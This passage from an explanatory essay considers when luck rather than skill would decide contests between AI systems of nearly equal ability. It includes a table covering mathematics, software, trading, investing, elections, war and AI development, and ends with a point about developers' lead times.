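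AI systems can also get more trials than people, because a developer can run many copies at once. This helps most in mathematics and programming, where a system can check all its attempts and submit only the best one. In other fields, the copies' shared mistakes limit how much the extra trials help.

### Which contests luck would decide

The table applies the four conditions to two AI systems of nearly equal skill. The noise levels follow the earlier comparison of six fields. No one has measured luck's share directly except in long-term investing, so the entries are judgements about what would happen under the stated assumptions.

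| Contest | Luck would mostly decide if | Skill would mostly decide if |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The first to prove one particular theorem takes the whole prize | The rivals work on many problems, or only one of them can solve the problem at all |
| Software with tests | Buyers choose by a short or saturated benchmark | The work has many steps and small differences in error rates add up |
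| Fast trading | All copies of a system take the same position | The system makes thousands of nearly independent trades |
| Long-term investing | The rivals make a few large bets, which is the usual case | One rival has information or methods that the other lacks and can keep them secret |
| Elections | The race is close and both campaigns have similar systems | Only one campaign has a system that persuades voters much better than people do |
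| War | Near-equal sides fight one decisive battle | One side is far ahead, or can correct mistakes over a long campaign |
| AI development | The developers stay a few weeks apart and the first to reach a certain level gains a lasting advantage | AI-assisted research widens the leader's advantage faster than rivals can copy it |

The last row could change quickly. If two developers are seven weeks apart, a failed training run or a late chip delivery can reverse their order. If faster research turned that seven-week lead into one that took a follower a year to close, an ordinary delay would no longer be enough to reverse the order. Luck might still have decided which developer was ahead when the speed-up began.
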